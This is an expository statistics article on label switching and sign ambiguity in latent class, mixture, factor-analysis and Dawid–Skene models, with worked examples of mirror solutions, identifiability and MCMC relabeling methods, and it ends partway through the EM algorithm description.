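# Label Switching and Sign Ambiguity in Models That Infer Labels Without Supervision

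## What unlabeled data leaves undecided

Label switching is a property of statistical models that sort unlabeled data into hidden classes. Such a model may find the groups correctly, but it fits the data equally well if the groups' names are swapped. With two classes, statisticians also call this a sign ambiguity, because swapping the names reverses every label. The problem arises in medical testing when no definitive test exists, in crowdsourced annotation, in combining classifiers' votes, and in unsupervised truth probes, which researchers use to infer from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true.

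Most of the difficulty appears in a small case where three labelers each answer yes or no about the same items and nobody knows the correct answers. A labeler can be a person, a diagnostic test, a classifier or a language model acting as a judge. An item's true category, which no one observes, is its *latent class*, and a latent class model infers it from the pattern of answers. The method is old but still in use. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to estimate how often a language model misclassifies text, under some conditions without any human-checked answers.

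The prevalence $p$ is the share of items that are truly positive. A labeler's *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that it answers yes on a truly positive item, and its *specificity* $t$ is the probability that it answers no on a truly negative one. Their average is the *balanced accuracy*, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. A *confusion matrix* holds the same information as $s$ and $t$ in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer, and it works for any number of classes. Most methods in this field also assume *conditional independence*, which means that among items of the same true class, one labeler's errors carry no information about another's. Two labelers with sensitivities of 0.9 would then both answer yes on 81% of the truly positive items.

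### The mirror solution

Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, write the share of yes answers from one labeler as $ps + (1-p)(1-t)$, where $p$ is the share of items that are positive, $s$ is the labeler's sensitivity and $t$ is its specificity. The first term counts correct yeses and the second counts false alarms. If 30% of the items are positive and the labeler has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, the yes rate is 0.27 + 0.14, or 41%. If 70% of the items are positive and the labeler is much less accurate, with sensitivity 0.2 and specificity 0.1, the yes rate is 0.14 + 0.27, which is also 41%.

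Agreement between labelers does not separate the two cases either. Two of the good labelers, erring independently, both answer yes on $0.3 \times 0.9^2 + 0.7 \times 0.2^2$ = 27.1% of the items. For two of the dreadful ones the sum is $0.7 \times 0.2^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2$, which is the same number. With three labelers of equal quality, the complete picture looks like this (all figures are percentages of items):

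| Yes votes out of three | Positives, if p = 0.3, s = 0.9, t = 0.8 | Negatives, same case | Positives, if p = 0.7, s = 0.2, t = 0.1 | Negatives, same case | Total observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 21.87 | 22.43 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 7.29 | 14.01 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 26.88 | 26.88 | 0.81 | 27.69 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 35.84 | 35.84 | 0.03 | 35.87 |

Only the last column is visible to anyone without the answer key.

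The labelers need not be equally good for this to happen. Write $v_i = 1$ if labeler $i$ answers yes and $v_i = 0$ if the answer is no. Under conditional independence the probability of a whole pattern of votes is

$$p\prod_i s_i^{v_i}(1-s_i)^{1-v_i} \;+\; (1-p)\prod_i (1-t_i)^{v_i}\,t_i^{1-v_i}.$$

Replacing $p$ with $1-p$, every $s_i$ with $1-t_i$ and every $t_i$ with $1-s_i$ swaps the two terms, so their sum does not change. This exchanges the two rows of each labeler's confusion matrix and leaves the columns in place. The rows can be exchanged because they are the true classes, which the data do not name, while the columns are the labeler's recorded answers. Each labeler's balanced accuracy becomes one minus its old value, so 0.85 in the example becomes 0.15.

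Conditional independence shortened the formula, but the symmetry holds without it. The total is a sum over the classes, so their order does not change it, whatever distribution of votes each class produces.

The exchange is undetectable only if it includes the prevalence and all the labelers. If only one labeler in the example switched to sensitivity 0.2 and specificity 0.1 while the prevalence stayed at 30%, that labeler's yes rate would rise noticeably, from 41% to 69%. Votes can therefore show that two labelers tend to agree with each other, or that a third tends to disagree with them, but not which side is right. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) describe an "inherent ±1 sign ambiguity" in the problem. They measure prevalence by the class imbalance $b$, the share of positives minus the share of negatives, which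 the exchange changes from −0.4 to +0.4 in the example.

*Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* (Walter and Franco, 2008) examines data from a Brazilian study of cervical cancer. Three laboratories, in Montreal, São Paulo and London, had classified DNA samples for a variant of the p53 gene, and any two of them agreed on only 71% to 78% of the samples. The adjusted odds ratio linking genotype to cancer ranged from 1.5 to 8.0, depending on how the original investigators handled the disagreements. Walter and Franco used latent class models to estimate the laboratories' accuracy along with the association. They warn that such a model usually has two sets of estimates with the same likelihood, "mirror images" of one another. They consider the choice easy in practice, since a sensitivity of 90% is far more plausible than a false-positive rate of 90%. That seems right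 for a genotyping laboratory, but it relies on prior knowledge about laboratories. The choice also affects the estimated association, because exchanging the names of the two genotype classes turns an odds ratio of 4 into 1/4 and makes a risk factor appear protective.

### Why more votes do not settle it

Choosing an *orientation* means deciding which recovered class gets which name. A short argument shows that unlabeled data cannot determine the correct orientation, however large the sample or clever the method.

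Suppose a procedure receives the votes and outputs either "30% positive, good labelers" or "70% positive, bad labelers". Let $q$ be the probability that it outputs the first. Both situations produce votes with the same distribution, so $q$ is the same in both. The procedure is therefore right with probability $q$ in one situation and $1-q$ in the other, and in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. This holds for any such procedure and any number of items. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) applies the same reasoning to classifiers that may rely on a misleading shortcut. If two accounts of which feature is genuine and which is the shortcut imply the same data, a classifier's accuracies under the two accounts, on the items where the features conflict, add up to 1.

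Majority voting is a procedure with $q = 1$, so the argument covers it even though it uses only the votes and always gives an answer. In the table above, it classifies 91.9% of the items correctly if the labelers are good and 8.1% if they are bad, and its output is identical in the two cases. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, objects to using it to grade classifiers for the related reason that the accuracies it yields always look sensible, even when its assumptions are wildly wrong.

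Corrada-Emmanuel's method expresses the frequencies of the eight possible vote patterns of three classifiers as eight polynomial equations and solves them exactly, assuming independent errors. The equations reduce to a quadratic in the prevalence, with exactly two solutions, one of which is correct. For the example here, the quadratic is $p^2 - p + 0.21 = 0$, with roots 0.3 and 0.7. A larger sample estimates the 0.21 more precisely, which moves both roots closer to their correct values but does not eliminate either one.

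Language models that grade other models' work raise the same issue, because people often use them where no answer key exists. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two judges that disagree about which answers are correct cannot both be perfect, which we can tell without knowing the answers. Full agreement doesn't show whether the judges are right, since both may be wrong.

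The number of equivalent solutions grows quickly with the number of classes. With $K$ classes, the rows of every confusion matrix can appear in any of $K!$ orders, provided the prevalences follow the same order. A judge who compares two answers and reports "first is better", "second is better" or "tie" uses three classes, which have six equivalent labelings. Five classes have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) proves a version of this result for machine-learning systems in which many clients each train on their own blend of tasks. Renumbering the tasks does not change the clients' data, the models they upload or the shared unlabeled corpus.

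### Too few labelers is a different problem

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) sets out the standard vocabulary. Parameters are *identifiable* in the strict sense if different values always produce different distributions of the data. No latent class model with $K \geq 2$ freely named classes is identifiable in this sense, because at least $K!$ parameter settings produce each distribution. Parameters are *identifiable up to relabeling* if the data determine them except for a permutation of the class names, which leaves a short, known list of candidates.

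With too few labelers, infinitely many sets of parameter values fit the data. Lewis and Torgerson explain this by counting the unknowns and the independent numbers available to estimate them. One labeler gives one number, the yes rate, but there are three unknowns ($p$, $s$ and $t$). Two labelers give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns. With three labelers there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, because the shares of the eight vote patterns must add up to one.

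With only two of the three labelers in the running example, the data consist of a 41% yes rate for each and a 27.1% rate at which both answer yes. The setting $p = 0.3$, $s = 0.9$, $t = 0.8$ reproduces these figures, but so does $p = 0.5$, $s = 0.731$, $t = 0.911$, which is neither the original nor its mirror. Even if one assumes that the two labelers are equally good and better than chance, every prevalence from about 23% to 62% fits the data exactly for some sensitivity and specificity. Adding the third labeler back distinguishes the two settings, because the first predicts that all three answer yes on 22.4% of the items and the second predicts 19.6%. The mirror solution still fits, however many labelers are added.

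*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* analyzes 93 specimens from infected foot wounds. Estimates from a model based on two tests, a DNA test and a bacterial culture, depended on the starting values of the computation because many parameter settings fitted the same two-by-two table. The researchers interpreted the error rates only after adding a third test, a microscope stain.

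A second population can also supply the missing numbers. Two labelers suffice if the two populations have different prevalences and each labeler is equally accurate in both, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. Splitting a large sample at random does not work, as Erdfelder and Moshagen (2013) point out in *Conjoint measurement of disorder prevalence, test sensitivity, and test specificity*. The pieces all have the same prevalence apart from sampling error, so they only repeat the same three numbers. A split by age group or profession can work if prevalence differs between the groups.

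Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns is a rough guide to whether the solution is unique, and it can mislead. Lewis and Torgerson describe the parameters as uniquely estimated when there are seven equations in seven unknowns, but the mirror solution, with the two labels swapped, fits equally well. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 parameters and 15 independent numbers to fit them to, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit each one. Allman and colleagues also show that $2\lceil \log_2 K \rceil + 1$ conditionally independent yes-or-no labelers are enough to determine the parameters for $K$ classes, up to swapping the labels. Two classes need three labelers by this rule, and three or four classes need five. The guarantee is "generic",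 meaning that it can fail for exceptional parameter values, such as when two classes produce identical votes. It also depends on the independence assumption. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the three-test case and concludes that they have no basis when that assumption fails.

Many authors write "identifiability" without the qualifier "up to relabeling." In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) state that they use the word to mean generic identifiability up to relabeling, which they consider enough for most applications. It probably is enough for their purpose, adding a hidden variable that improves a dataset, because the names of the variable's values don't matter there. It is not enough for someone who wants to know whether a labeler scores 85% or 15%, because relabeling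 can turn one score into the other.

### Finding, matching and naming the groups

A model can find the groups from unlabeled data if there are enough labelers and the assumptions about their errors hold. Keeping the labels consistent from one run, sample or subset to the next is a separate task, and so is giving each group its correct name.

A fitting program may return either solution, so the labels need to be consistent across runs before the results are combined. Suppose one run on the three labelers' votes returns a prevalence of 30% and a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and a second run returns 70% and 0.15. Averaging them gives 50% and 0.5, which would mean that half the items are positive and the labelers are guessing. Neither run supports that conclusion. Matching the groups across runs by the items they contain fixes the average, but both runs could still have the positive and negative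 labels swapped.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) addresses all three tasks in one problem. The data are recordings of several demonstrators, such as people playing a game. They show who is acting and what happens next but omit the actions. If the demonstrators behave differently enough, one can recover the actions available at each state up to a permutation. The permutation may differ between states, so the action labeled 1 in one state may be labeled 2 in another. Schur proves that if the effects of the actions vary continuously across a connected space of states, and no two actions coincide, the same permutation applies in every state, and a small amount of labeled data is then enough to determine it.

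Research that combines labeled and unlabeled data divides the task similarly. In *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), the learner uses unlabeled data to find approximate boundaries between the groups and labeled data to determine which group is which class. Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2026) note in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* that partial labels resolve the ambiguity as long as both classes have some chance of appearing among the labeled items.

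Very few labels may be needed to settle the orientation. *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling* (2007) reports a 1995 analysis in which Castelli and Cover found that, once unlimited unlabeled data have fixed everything else, labeled samples are exponentially more valuable for classification than unlabeled ones. In the running example, suppose an expert picks at random an item on which all three labelers answered yes, checks it, and finds it positive. That result is 39 times as likely if the labelers are good as if they are bad (21.87 against 0.56 in the table). A second such result multiplies the odds by 39 again, to more than 1,500 to 1, whereas a million more unchecked votes would not change them. If nobody can check even one item, the orientation has to come from some other *anchor*, a fact or assumption from outside the unlabeled data. The usual anchor is the assumption that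 labelers do better than chance.

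## Label switching in mixture models

In the three-labeler example, two runs found the same groups but gave them opposite names, so averaging the runs made good labelers look like guessers. In Bayesian statistics, the same problem can occur within a single run. Statisticians have studied it mostly in mixture models, which sort measurements rather than votes. The latent classes in these models are called *components*, and each has its own distribution of measurements. Karl Pearson fitted one of the first mixture models in 1894, to the body proportions of 1,000 crabs. W. F. R. Weldon, who supplied the measurements, suspected that the crabs came from two subspecies.

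### Why the components are interchangeable

Suppose there are $n$ measurements $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $K$ components. Component $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is its share of the items, and parameters $\theta_k$, such as a mean and a variance. The likelihood, which measures how well given parameter values fit the whole dataset, is

$$L(w,\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f(x_i\mid\theta_k).$$

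As with the labelers' votes, renumbering the components only reorders the terms of each inner sum, so all $K!$ numberings have the same likelihood.

This does little harm to someone who only wants the best-fitting parameters, because a fitting program climbs to one of the equally high peaks and stops there. A Bayesian analysis, however, keeps the whole range of plausible values. It multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which expresses what the analyst believed beforehand, and rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. An analyst who knows nothing that distinguishes the components will usually give them all the same prior. Renumbering the components then changes neither the likelihood nor the prior, so the posterior stays the same too. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) note in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* that if the posterior has one peak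 under a given numbering, it has $K!$ peaks in all, and that every component's mean has the same posterior distribution.

### What switching does to averages

Analysts rarely have a formula for the posterior, so they sample from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a long sequence of parameter values, called a chain, in which each draw randomly modifies the one before. The modification rules ensure that, in the long run, the fraction of draws in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. The most popular version for mixtures is the Gibbs sampler, which alternates two steps. It randomly assigns each item to a component, with probabilities computed from the current parameters, and then draws new parameters given those assignments. The analyst averages the draws to estimate each parameter.

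Neither step depends on what a component means, so the group that was component 1 early in the run may be component 2 later. For example, a mixture of two normal distributions might have weights 0.3 and 0.7, means 0 and 3, and standard deviations of 1. With plenty of data, nearly all draws lie close to one of two labelings, and a chain that explores the posterior properly spends half its time near each.

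| | Weight 1 | Mean 1 | Weight 2 | Mean 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First labeling | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Second labeling | 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average over the run | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The averages describe a single bell curve centered on 1.5, but the mean of all the measurements is 2.1. The curve's density at 1.5 is 0.40, while the true density there is 0.13. More data would not help. According to Stan's *Label switching in mixture models*, a page in the manual of a widely used sampling program, the posterior mean of the weight in a two-component model is 1/2 whatever the data are.

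The same thing happens with real data. Jasra and colleagues fitted two components to the heights of 454 plants of two types, and the raw averages for the two means were 13.824 and 13.819 centimeters. For Pearson's crabs, they shuffled the labels of the draws to make the effect clearer, and every crab's probability of belonging to component 1 was near one half. The draws of the means still had two distinct peaks, one for each putative subspecies, but averaging by label had hidden them.

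### Chains that never switch

A chain that stays in one labeling gives sensible-looking averages, but staying there is a sign that it isn't exploring the full posterior. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 measurements from four well-separated components, with means of −3, 0, 3 and 6, and ran a Gibbs sampler for 150,000 iterations after a warm-up period. It recovered the four means but visited only one of the 24 equivalent peaks. A second sampler reached 22 of them by using tempering, which temporarily flattens the posterior so that the chain can cross the valleys between peaks.

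The 23 missing peaks contain no new information, as Celeux, Hurn and Robert argued in 2000, because they are copies of the peak the sampler found. But a posterior can also have several peaks because the data support different explanations, and a sampler that cannot move between copies may not reach those peaks either. Jasra and colleagues found that a sampler with a fixed number of components missed a genuine peak of this kind in the crab data. In 2001, Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter proposed forcing the chain to switch by renumbering the components at random after every iteration. This guarantees visits to all $K!$ copies, but it does not help the chain reach a different explanation, and it hides the failure to switch that would have warned the analyst.

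The usual check on convergence is to run several chains from different starting points and compute $\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value near 1 means that the chains agree. With interchangeable components, $\hat R$ can mislead in both directions. Suppose two chains for the example above settle in opposite labelings, so that one has the first mean near 0 and the other has it near 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $\hat R$ is about 21, although the chains have found the same two groups. If both settle in the same labeling, $\hat R$ is about 1, although neither has crossed to the other peak. If both switch often, $\hat R$ is again about 1, but the average for each mean is 1.5, which is near neither group's mean. Computing $\hat R$ for the log-likelihood, which does not depend on the labels, avoids the false alarm in the first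 case but would still not reveal two chains stuck in the same labeling.

### What can be estimated without names

Label switching is harmless for quantities that don't depend on how the components are labeled. One example is the predictive density, the model's probability density for a new measurement. In the mixture above, the predictive density at 1.5 is 0.13 under either labeling, so averaging over the labelings also gives 0.13. Averaging the parameters first and then computing the density gives the wrong value.

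Label switching also doesn't affect the probability that two items belong to the same component. Suppose an item measured at 0 has a 97.5% chance of coming from the component centered on 0, and an item measured at 3 has a 0.5% chance. The chance that they share a component is then about 3%, whichever component is numbered 1. But averaging each item's membership probabilities over both labelings before combining them would give 50% for every pair of items.

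Pairwise probabilities are enough to group a dataset. Jasra and colleagues describe a method by Hurn, Justel and Robert (2003) that adds a penalty of one for every pair of items that a proposed grouping wrongly joins or separates, and searches for the grouping with the smallest expected penalty. The search is slow, and each new question requires its own penalty and search. In their applied work, Jasra and colleagues use such label-free methods when they want a single answer, such as a clustering, and relabel the draws when they want many quantities that depend on the labels.

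In *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials*, Sisti, McCreedy and Gutman (2025) analyze a trial of personalized music for 976 people with dementia in 54 nursing homes. Their model sorts the homes into latent strata according to how they carried out the program. The average effect of the music over all strata does not depend on how the strata are numbered, but the effect in "stratum 2" is meaningful only if stratum 2 is the same group of homes throughout the run.

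### Sorting the components

For questions about a specific component, the simplest remedy is an ordering constraint. After the run, the analyst renumbers the components in each draw from smallest mean to largest, so that component 1 always has the smallest. This works almost perfectly in the two-component example, because with plenty of data a draw of the lower mean almost never exceeds a draw of the higher one.

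*Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (Stephens, 2000) showed that such constraints fail in general. The problem arises when components overlap on the parameter that the analyst sorts by. Suppose two components both have a true mean of 1 and differ only in their variance, and that the draws of each mean vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Sorting always assigns the smaller draw to component 1, so the averages come out at 0.72 and 1.28. Sorting alone creates this gap. It also removes any uncertainty about the order, so an analyst who uses the sorted draws to estimate the probability that the first mean exceeds the second will always get zero, as the Stan manual explains.

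The effect appears in a standard test case, the velocities of 82 galaxies. Jasra and colleagues fitted six components and sorted them by mean. The distributions for the second and fifth means still had more than one peak, so the sorting had not isolated a single labeling. Sorting gave estimates of 22.2 and 25.6 thousand kilometers per second for the fourth and fifth means, while Stephens's method, described below, gave 22.7 and 22.9. Jasra and colleagues think the second pair represents the posterior more accurately. They also note that sorting amounts to changing the prior, which becomes $K!$ times as large where the order holds and zero everywhere else. This adds a substantial assumption to an analysis that may have used identical priors to avoid making one.

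When each item has several measurements, the analyst must also choose what to sort by. *label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015) introduces a package for the statistical language R with eight relabeling methods and tests them on simulated points in a plane. Sorting the clusters by horizontal position did clearly worse than the other methods. Sorting them along a slanted line, chosen using a plot of the draws, did about as well as the best. So an ordering can work, but someone has to find the right one, which Jasra and colleagues think is almost impossible in problems with many dimensions.

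### Matching the draws to one another

Stephens's alternative does not rely on any one parameter. It renumbers each draw so that the draws agree as far as possible about which items belong together. Under draw $t$, item $i$ belongs to component $k$ with probability

$$p_{ik}^{(t)}=\frac{w_k^{(t)} f(x_i\mid\theta_k^{(t)})}{\sum_{l} w_l^{(t)} f(x_i\mid\theta_l^{(t)})}.$$

The algorithm has four steps:

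1. Choose a starting numbering for every draw, usually the one it came with.
2. Average the classification probabilities over all draws, using the current numberings, to get a table $q_{ik}$.
3. For each draw, find the permutation $\tau$ of the labels that minimizes $\sum_i\sum_k p_{i\tau(k)}^{(t)}\log\big(p_{i\tau(k)}^{(t)}/q_{ik}\big)$. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
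4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the total divergence no longer falls.

For example, suppose two items lie at 0 and 3, as before, and that the first two of three draws use the first labeling and the third uses the second. In the first two draws, the items have probabilities of 0.975 and 0.005 of belonging to component 1. In the third, the probabilities are 0.025 and 0.995. The averages over the three draws are 0.658 and 0.335. The third draw's divergence from these averages is about 2.0 as it stands and 0.7 with its labels swapped, so the algorithm swaps them. In the next round all three draws agree, so the divergence is zero and the procedure ends.

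If the draws had split evenly, every average would have been 0.5. Neither numbering of any draw would have been closer to the average, so the algorithm would have stopped without renumbering any draws. It can also stop at a local optimum, so Jasra and colleagues advise running it from several well-spread starting points.

Stephens's method needs a lot of memory because it stores a probability for every draw, item and component. For 10,000 draws, 256 fish and five components, one of Papastamoulis's examples, that is 12.8 million numbers. In 2010, Papastamoulis and George Iliopoulos proposed a method called ECR that needs less memory, because it uses only the component to which each draw assigned each item. The analyst picks one good draw as a *pivot*, for example the one with the highest posterior density, and renumbers every other draw to match the pivot on as many items as possible. If the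 pivot assigns five items to components 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and another draw assigns them to 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, the two agree on one item, and swapping labels 1 and 2 in the second draw raises that to four. Later versions of ECR remove the dependence on a single draw by updating the pivot after each round. A related method, pivotal reordering, compares parameters instead of assignments and picks the numbering that brings each draw's parameters closest to the pivot's.

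Trying every numbering soon becomes impractical, since nine components have 362,880 of them and a run may contain thousands of draws. Stephens's method and ECR avoid the enumeration because each optimizes a sum with one term per component. A $K \times K$ table can therefore list the term for giving each old label each new one. Finding the one-to-one matching with the best total is the assignment problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Pivotal reordering and probabilistic relabeling, as the package implements them, try all $K!$ numberings, and Papastamoulis left them out of the test with nine clusters. The times below cover the renumbering but not the preparation of its inputs.

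| Method | Seconds, 4 clusters | Seconds, 9 clusters | Items in the true cluster, 4 clusters | Items in the true cluster, 9 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting by horizontal position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| ECR with a fixed pivot | 2.5 | 9.1 | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| ECR with an updated pivot (first version) | 10.7 | 58.1 | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Stephens's algorithm | 25.7 | 431.3 | 94.0% | 92.9% |
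| Pivotal reordering | 0.8 | – | 94.0% | – |
| Probabilistic relabeling | 695.9 | – | 94.0% | – |

On these data there is little reason to use a method that takes more computation than ECR with a fixed pivot, but the comparison used only two simulated datasets, and the methods differ more on harder cases. In *Model based labeling for mixture models*, Yao (2011) found a way to check the labels of individual draws. He generated 400 measurements from two heavily overlapping components. The resulting chain of 5,000 draws apparently never switched, so its original labels were already consistent and any relabeling method should have left them unchanged. Sorting by mean changed 212 of the draws and Stephens's algorithm changed 76. Yao's own method, which fits a normal distribution and its mirror image to the draws, changed none and took half a second, compared with ten seconds for Stephens's. The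 test somewhat favors Yao's method, because a chain that has not yet switched has stayed near one peak, where a normal distribution fits well.

Sperrin, Jaki and Wit (2009), in *Probabilistic relabelling strategies for the label switching problem in Bayesian mixture models*, object that most methods treat one numbering of each draw as certain, even though two numberings may be almost equally plausible when components overlap. Their methods instead compute a probability for each numbering. For the galaxy data with three or four components, one numbering was nearly always much more probable than the others. With five, two numberings often had similar probabilities, which suggests that two of the components are barely distinguishable and that the model may have one too many.

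Sperrin and colleagues compared seven methods on simulated data and found that none was best in every case. With 100 measurements from two components whose true means were 0 and 0.1, sorting gave average estimates of −0.60 and 0.67, and Stephens's algorithm gave −0.22 and 0.27. With 50 measurements and true means of 0 and 2, sorting gave −0.02 and 1.90, while Stephens's algorithm gave 0.64 and 1.24. Sperrin and colleagues attribute Stephens's estimates in the second case to draws in which both components lie in the middle of the data with different variances. Renumbering the components in these draws cannot produce a low component and a high one.

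### Sign switching in factor analysis

The same problem arises when the hidden quantity is a scale rather than a set of classes. Factor analysis explains the correlations between several measurements, such as scores on six tests, by an unobserved factor, such as ability. Person $j$'s scores are

$$y_j=\mu+\lambda\,\eta_j+\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\mu$ contains the average scores, $\eta_j$ is the person's value on the factor, the *loadings* $\lambda$ say how strongly each test reflects the factor, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. If the factor has a variance of 1 and the noise has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the scores have the covariance matrix $\lambda\lambda^{\top}+\Sigma$. The loadings enter only through products of pairs. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a covariance of 0.72, and so do two tests with loadings of −0.9 and −0.8. Reversing every loading along with every person's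 factor value turns a scale of ability into a scale of inability, and the fit stays the same.

Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, measured how often sign ambiguity disrupts an ordinary analysis. They simulated 1,200 datasets with six measurements each and ran four chains on each dataset, using priors that treated positive and negative loadings alike. In 1,065 of the datasets (89%), the chains differed in sign, which is roughly the seven in eight expected if each chain's sign were random. In one typical dataset, one chain had negative loadings and three had positive ones, and each kept its sign to the end. The classic version of $\hat R$ for the loadings in that dataset was between 19 and 30. The newer version, which sampling software reports by default, was only about 1.5 because it replaces the draws with their ranks and so discards how far apart the chains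 are. That value is above the recommended limits, but an analyst could easily mistake it for mildly slow convergence.

Averaging over the chains pulls the loadings toward zero and distorts whatever the analyst computes from them. The deviance information criterion (DIC), a common score for comparing models, uses the averaged parameters to estimate how many parameters a model effectively has. The model here has 18 parameters, but the DIC's estimate averaged −1,307 over the 1,200 datasets. The estimate was negative in exactly the datasets where the chains disagreed about the sign. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh propose a version that uses only the likelihood of each draw, which is the same for both signs, and its estimate averaged 19.0.

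Analysts who need the loadings themselves often require the first one to be positive. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh object that this creates an artificial boundary and does not keep the other loadings from switching. For example, when the first loading is small and the true loadings are 0.05, 0.8 and 0.7, the constraint excludes their exact reversal but allows 0.05, −0.8 and −0.7, which fits almost as well. Aligning the signs after the run is safer, and Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh mention it as an established remedy. The simplest rule is the counterpart of pivotal reordering. The analyst picks one draw as the pivot, multiplies its loadings by the corresponding loadings of each other draw, and reverses the other draw if the products add up to a negative number. Every loading contributes to the decision, so one weak measurement cannot determine it. When the model has several factors, each can change sign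 separately, and the factors can also trade places.

### Consistent labels without a meaning

All these methods make a label refer to the same group throughout a run, but none can determine which group is the one of interest. In the worked example of Stephens's algorithm, the third draw was relabeled to match the other two because they were the majority. If two of the three draws had used the second labeling, the algorithm would have produced that labeling instead, with an equally low divergence. ECR and sign alignment take their labels from the pivot, whose own labels depend on where the chain happened to be at the time. Sperrin and colleagues note that applying the same further permutation to every draw in a relabeled run gives an equally valid result.

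Label switching affects even comparisons between methods. Papastamoulis could calculate the percentage of items each method placed correctly only because the true clusters of the simulated points were known. The program named each method's clusters in whatever way best matched the true ones. Yao points out that averaging a method's estimates over many simulated datasets raises the same difficulty, since component 1 in one dataset need not correspond to component 1 in the next, and that lining them up arbitrarily can make the comparison misleading.

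Labels can also be consistent without identifying the intended groups. For the 454 plants, Stephens's algorithm produced steady labels and two distinct sets of draws, but one component accounted for 80% of the plants. C. R. Rao's original 1948 analysis had estimated 57%. Jasra and colleagues, who had added a little random noise to Rao's rounded heights, believe that the relabeling worked and the model was at fault, because the two types of plant overlap too much in height to be separated using these data.

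A component gets its meaning from knowledge about the subject. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) infer hidden causes of answers to the World Values Survey. After fitting the model, they need a separate procedure to interpret one cause as economic hardship and another as cultural conservatism. Frühwirth-Schnatter suggested that an expert may know how the groups differ physically and can order them accordingly. Jasra and colleagues reply that such knowledge belongs in the prior, where it may prevent the switching altogether. Either way, the knowledge anchors the labels only if it is about the right thing. If the mixture with means of 0 and 3 describes a blood marker in sick and healthy people, sorting by mean reliably identifies the 30% of people with low readings, but whether they are the patients depends on whether the disease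 lowers or raises the marker.

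## The Dawid–Skene model of annotators

The Dawid–Skene model, on which many crowdsourcing methods build, does not determine which class name belongs to which inferred class. Unlike a blood measurement, an annotator's vote uses a class name, such as "sick", but the model allows each annotator to use the names in any way.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patients' true answers. In one of their datasets, five anaesthetists read forms on 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, some weeks apart. With four classes, each anaesthetist's confusion matrix has 12 free numbers. The five matrices and the shares of the four classes make 63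 unknowns to estimate from only 315 ratings.

### Counting with uncertain classes

Let $p_k$ be the share of items in class $k$, and let $\theta_{jkl}$ be the probability that labeler $j$ gives answer $l$ to an item of class $k$. These probabilities form row $k$ of the labeler's confusion matrix. If $n_{ijl}$ is the number of times labeler $j$ gave item $i$ the answer $l$, usually 0 or 1, the likelihood is

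$$L(p,\theta)=\prod_i\;\sum_k p_k\prod_j\prod_l \theta_{jkl}^{\,n_{ijl}}.$$

This is a mixture model with votes in place of measurements. The products over labelers and answers express conditional independence. A labeler who skipped an item contributes a factor of 1.

If someone knew the true classes, estimating the confusion matrices would be a matter of counting. If someone knew the matrices, Bayes's rule would give the probable class of each item. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess about one and alternates between the two calculations:

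1. Infer the classes. The probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$ is
$$q_{ik}=\frac{p_k\prod_{j,l}\theta_{jkl}^{\,n_{ijl}}}{\sum_{k'}p_{k'}\prod_{j,l}\theta_{jk'l}^{\,n_{ijl}}}.$$
2. Re-estimate the parameters by counting each item fractionally. An item with $q_{ik}=0.7$ counts as 0.7 of an item of class $k$. So $p_k$ is the average of $q_{ik}$ over the items, and
$$\theta_{jkl}=\frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\,n_{ijl}}{\sum_{l'}\sum_i q_{ik}\,n_{ijl'}}.$$

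No round can lower the likelihood, and the algorithm stops when the estimates settle.

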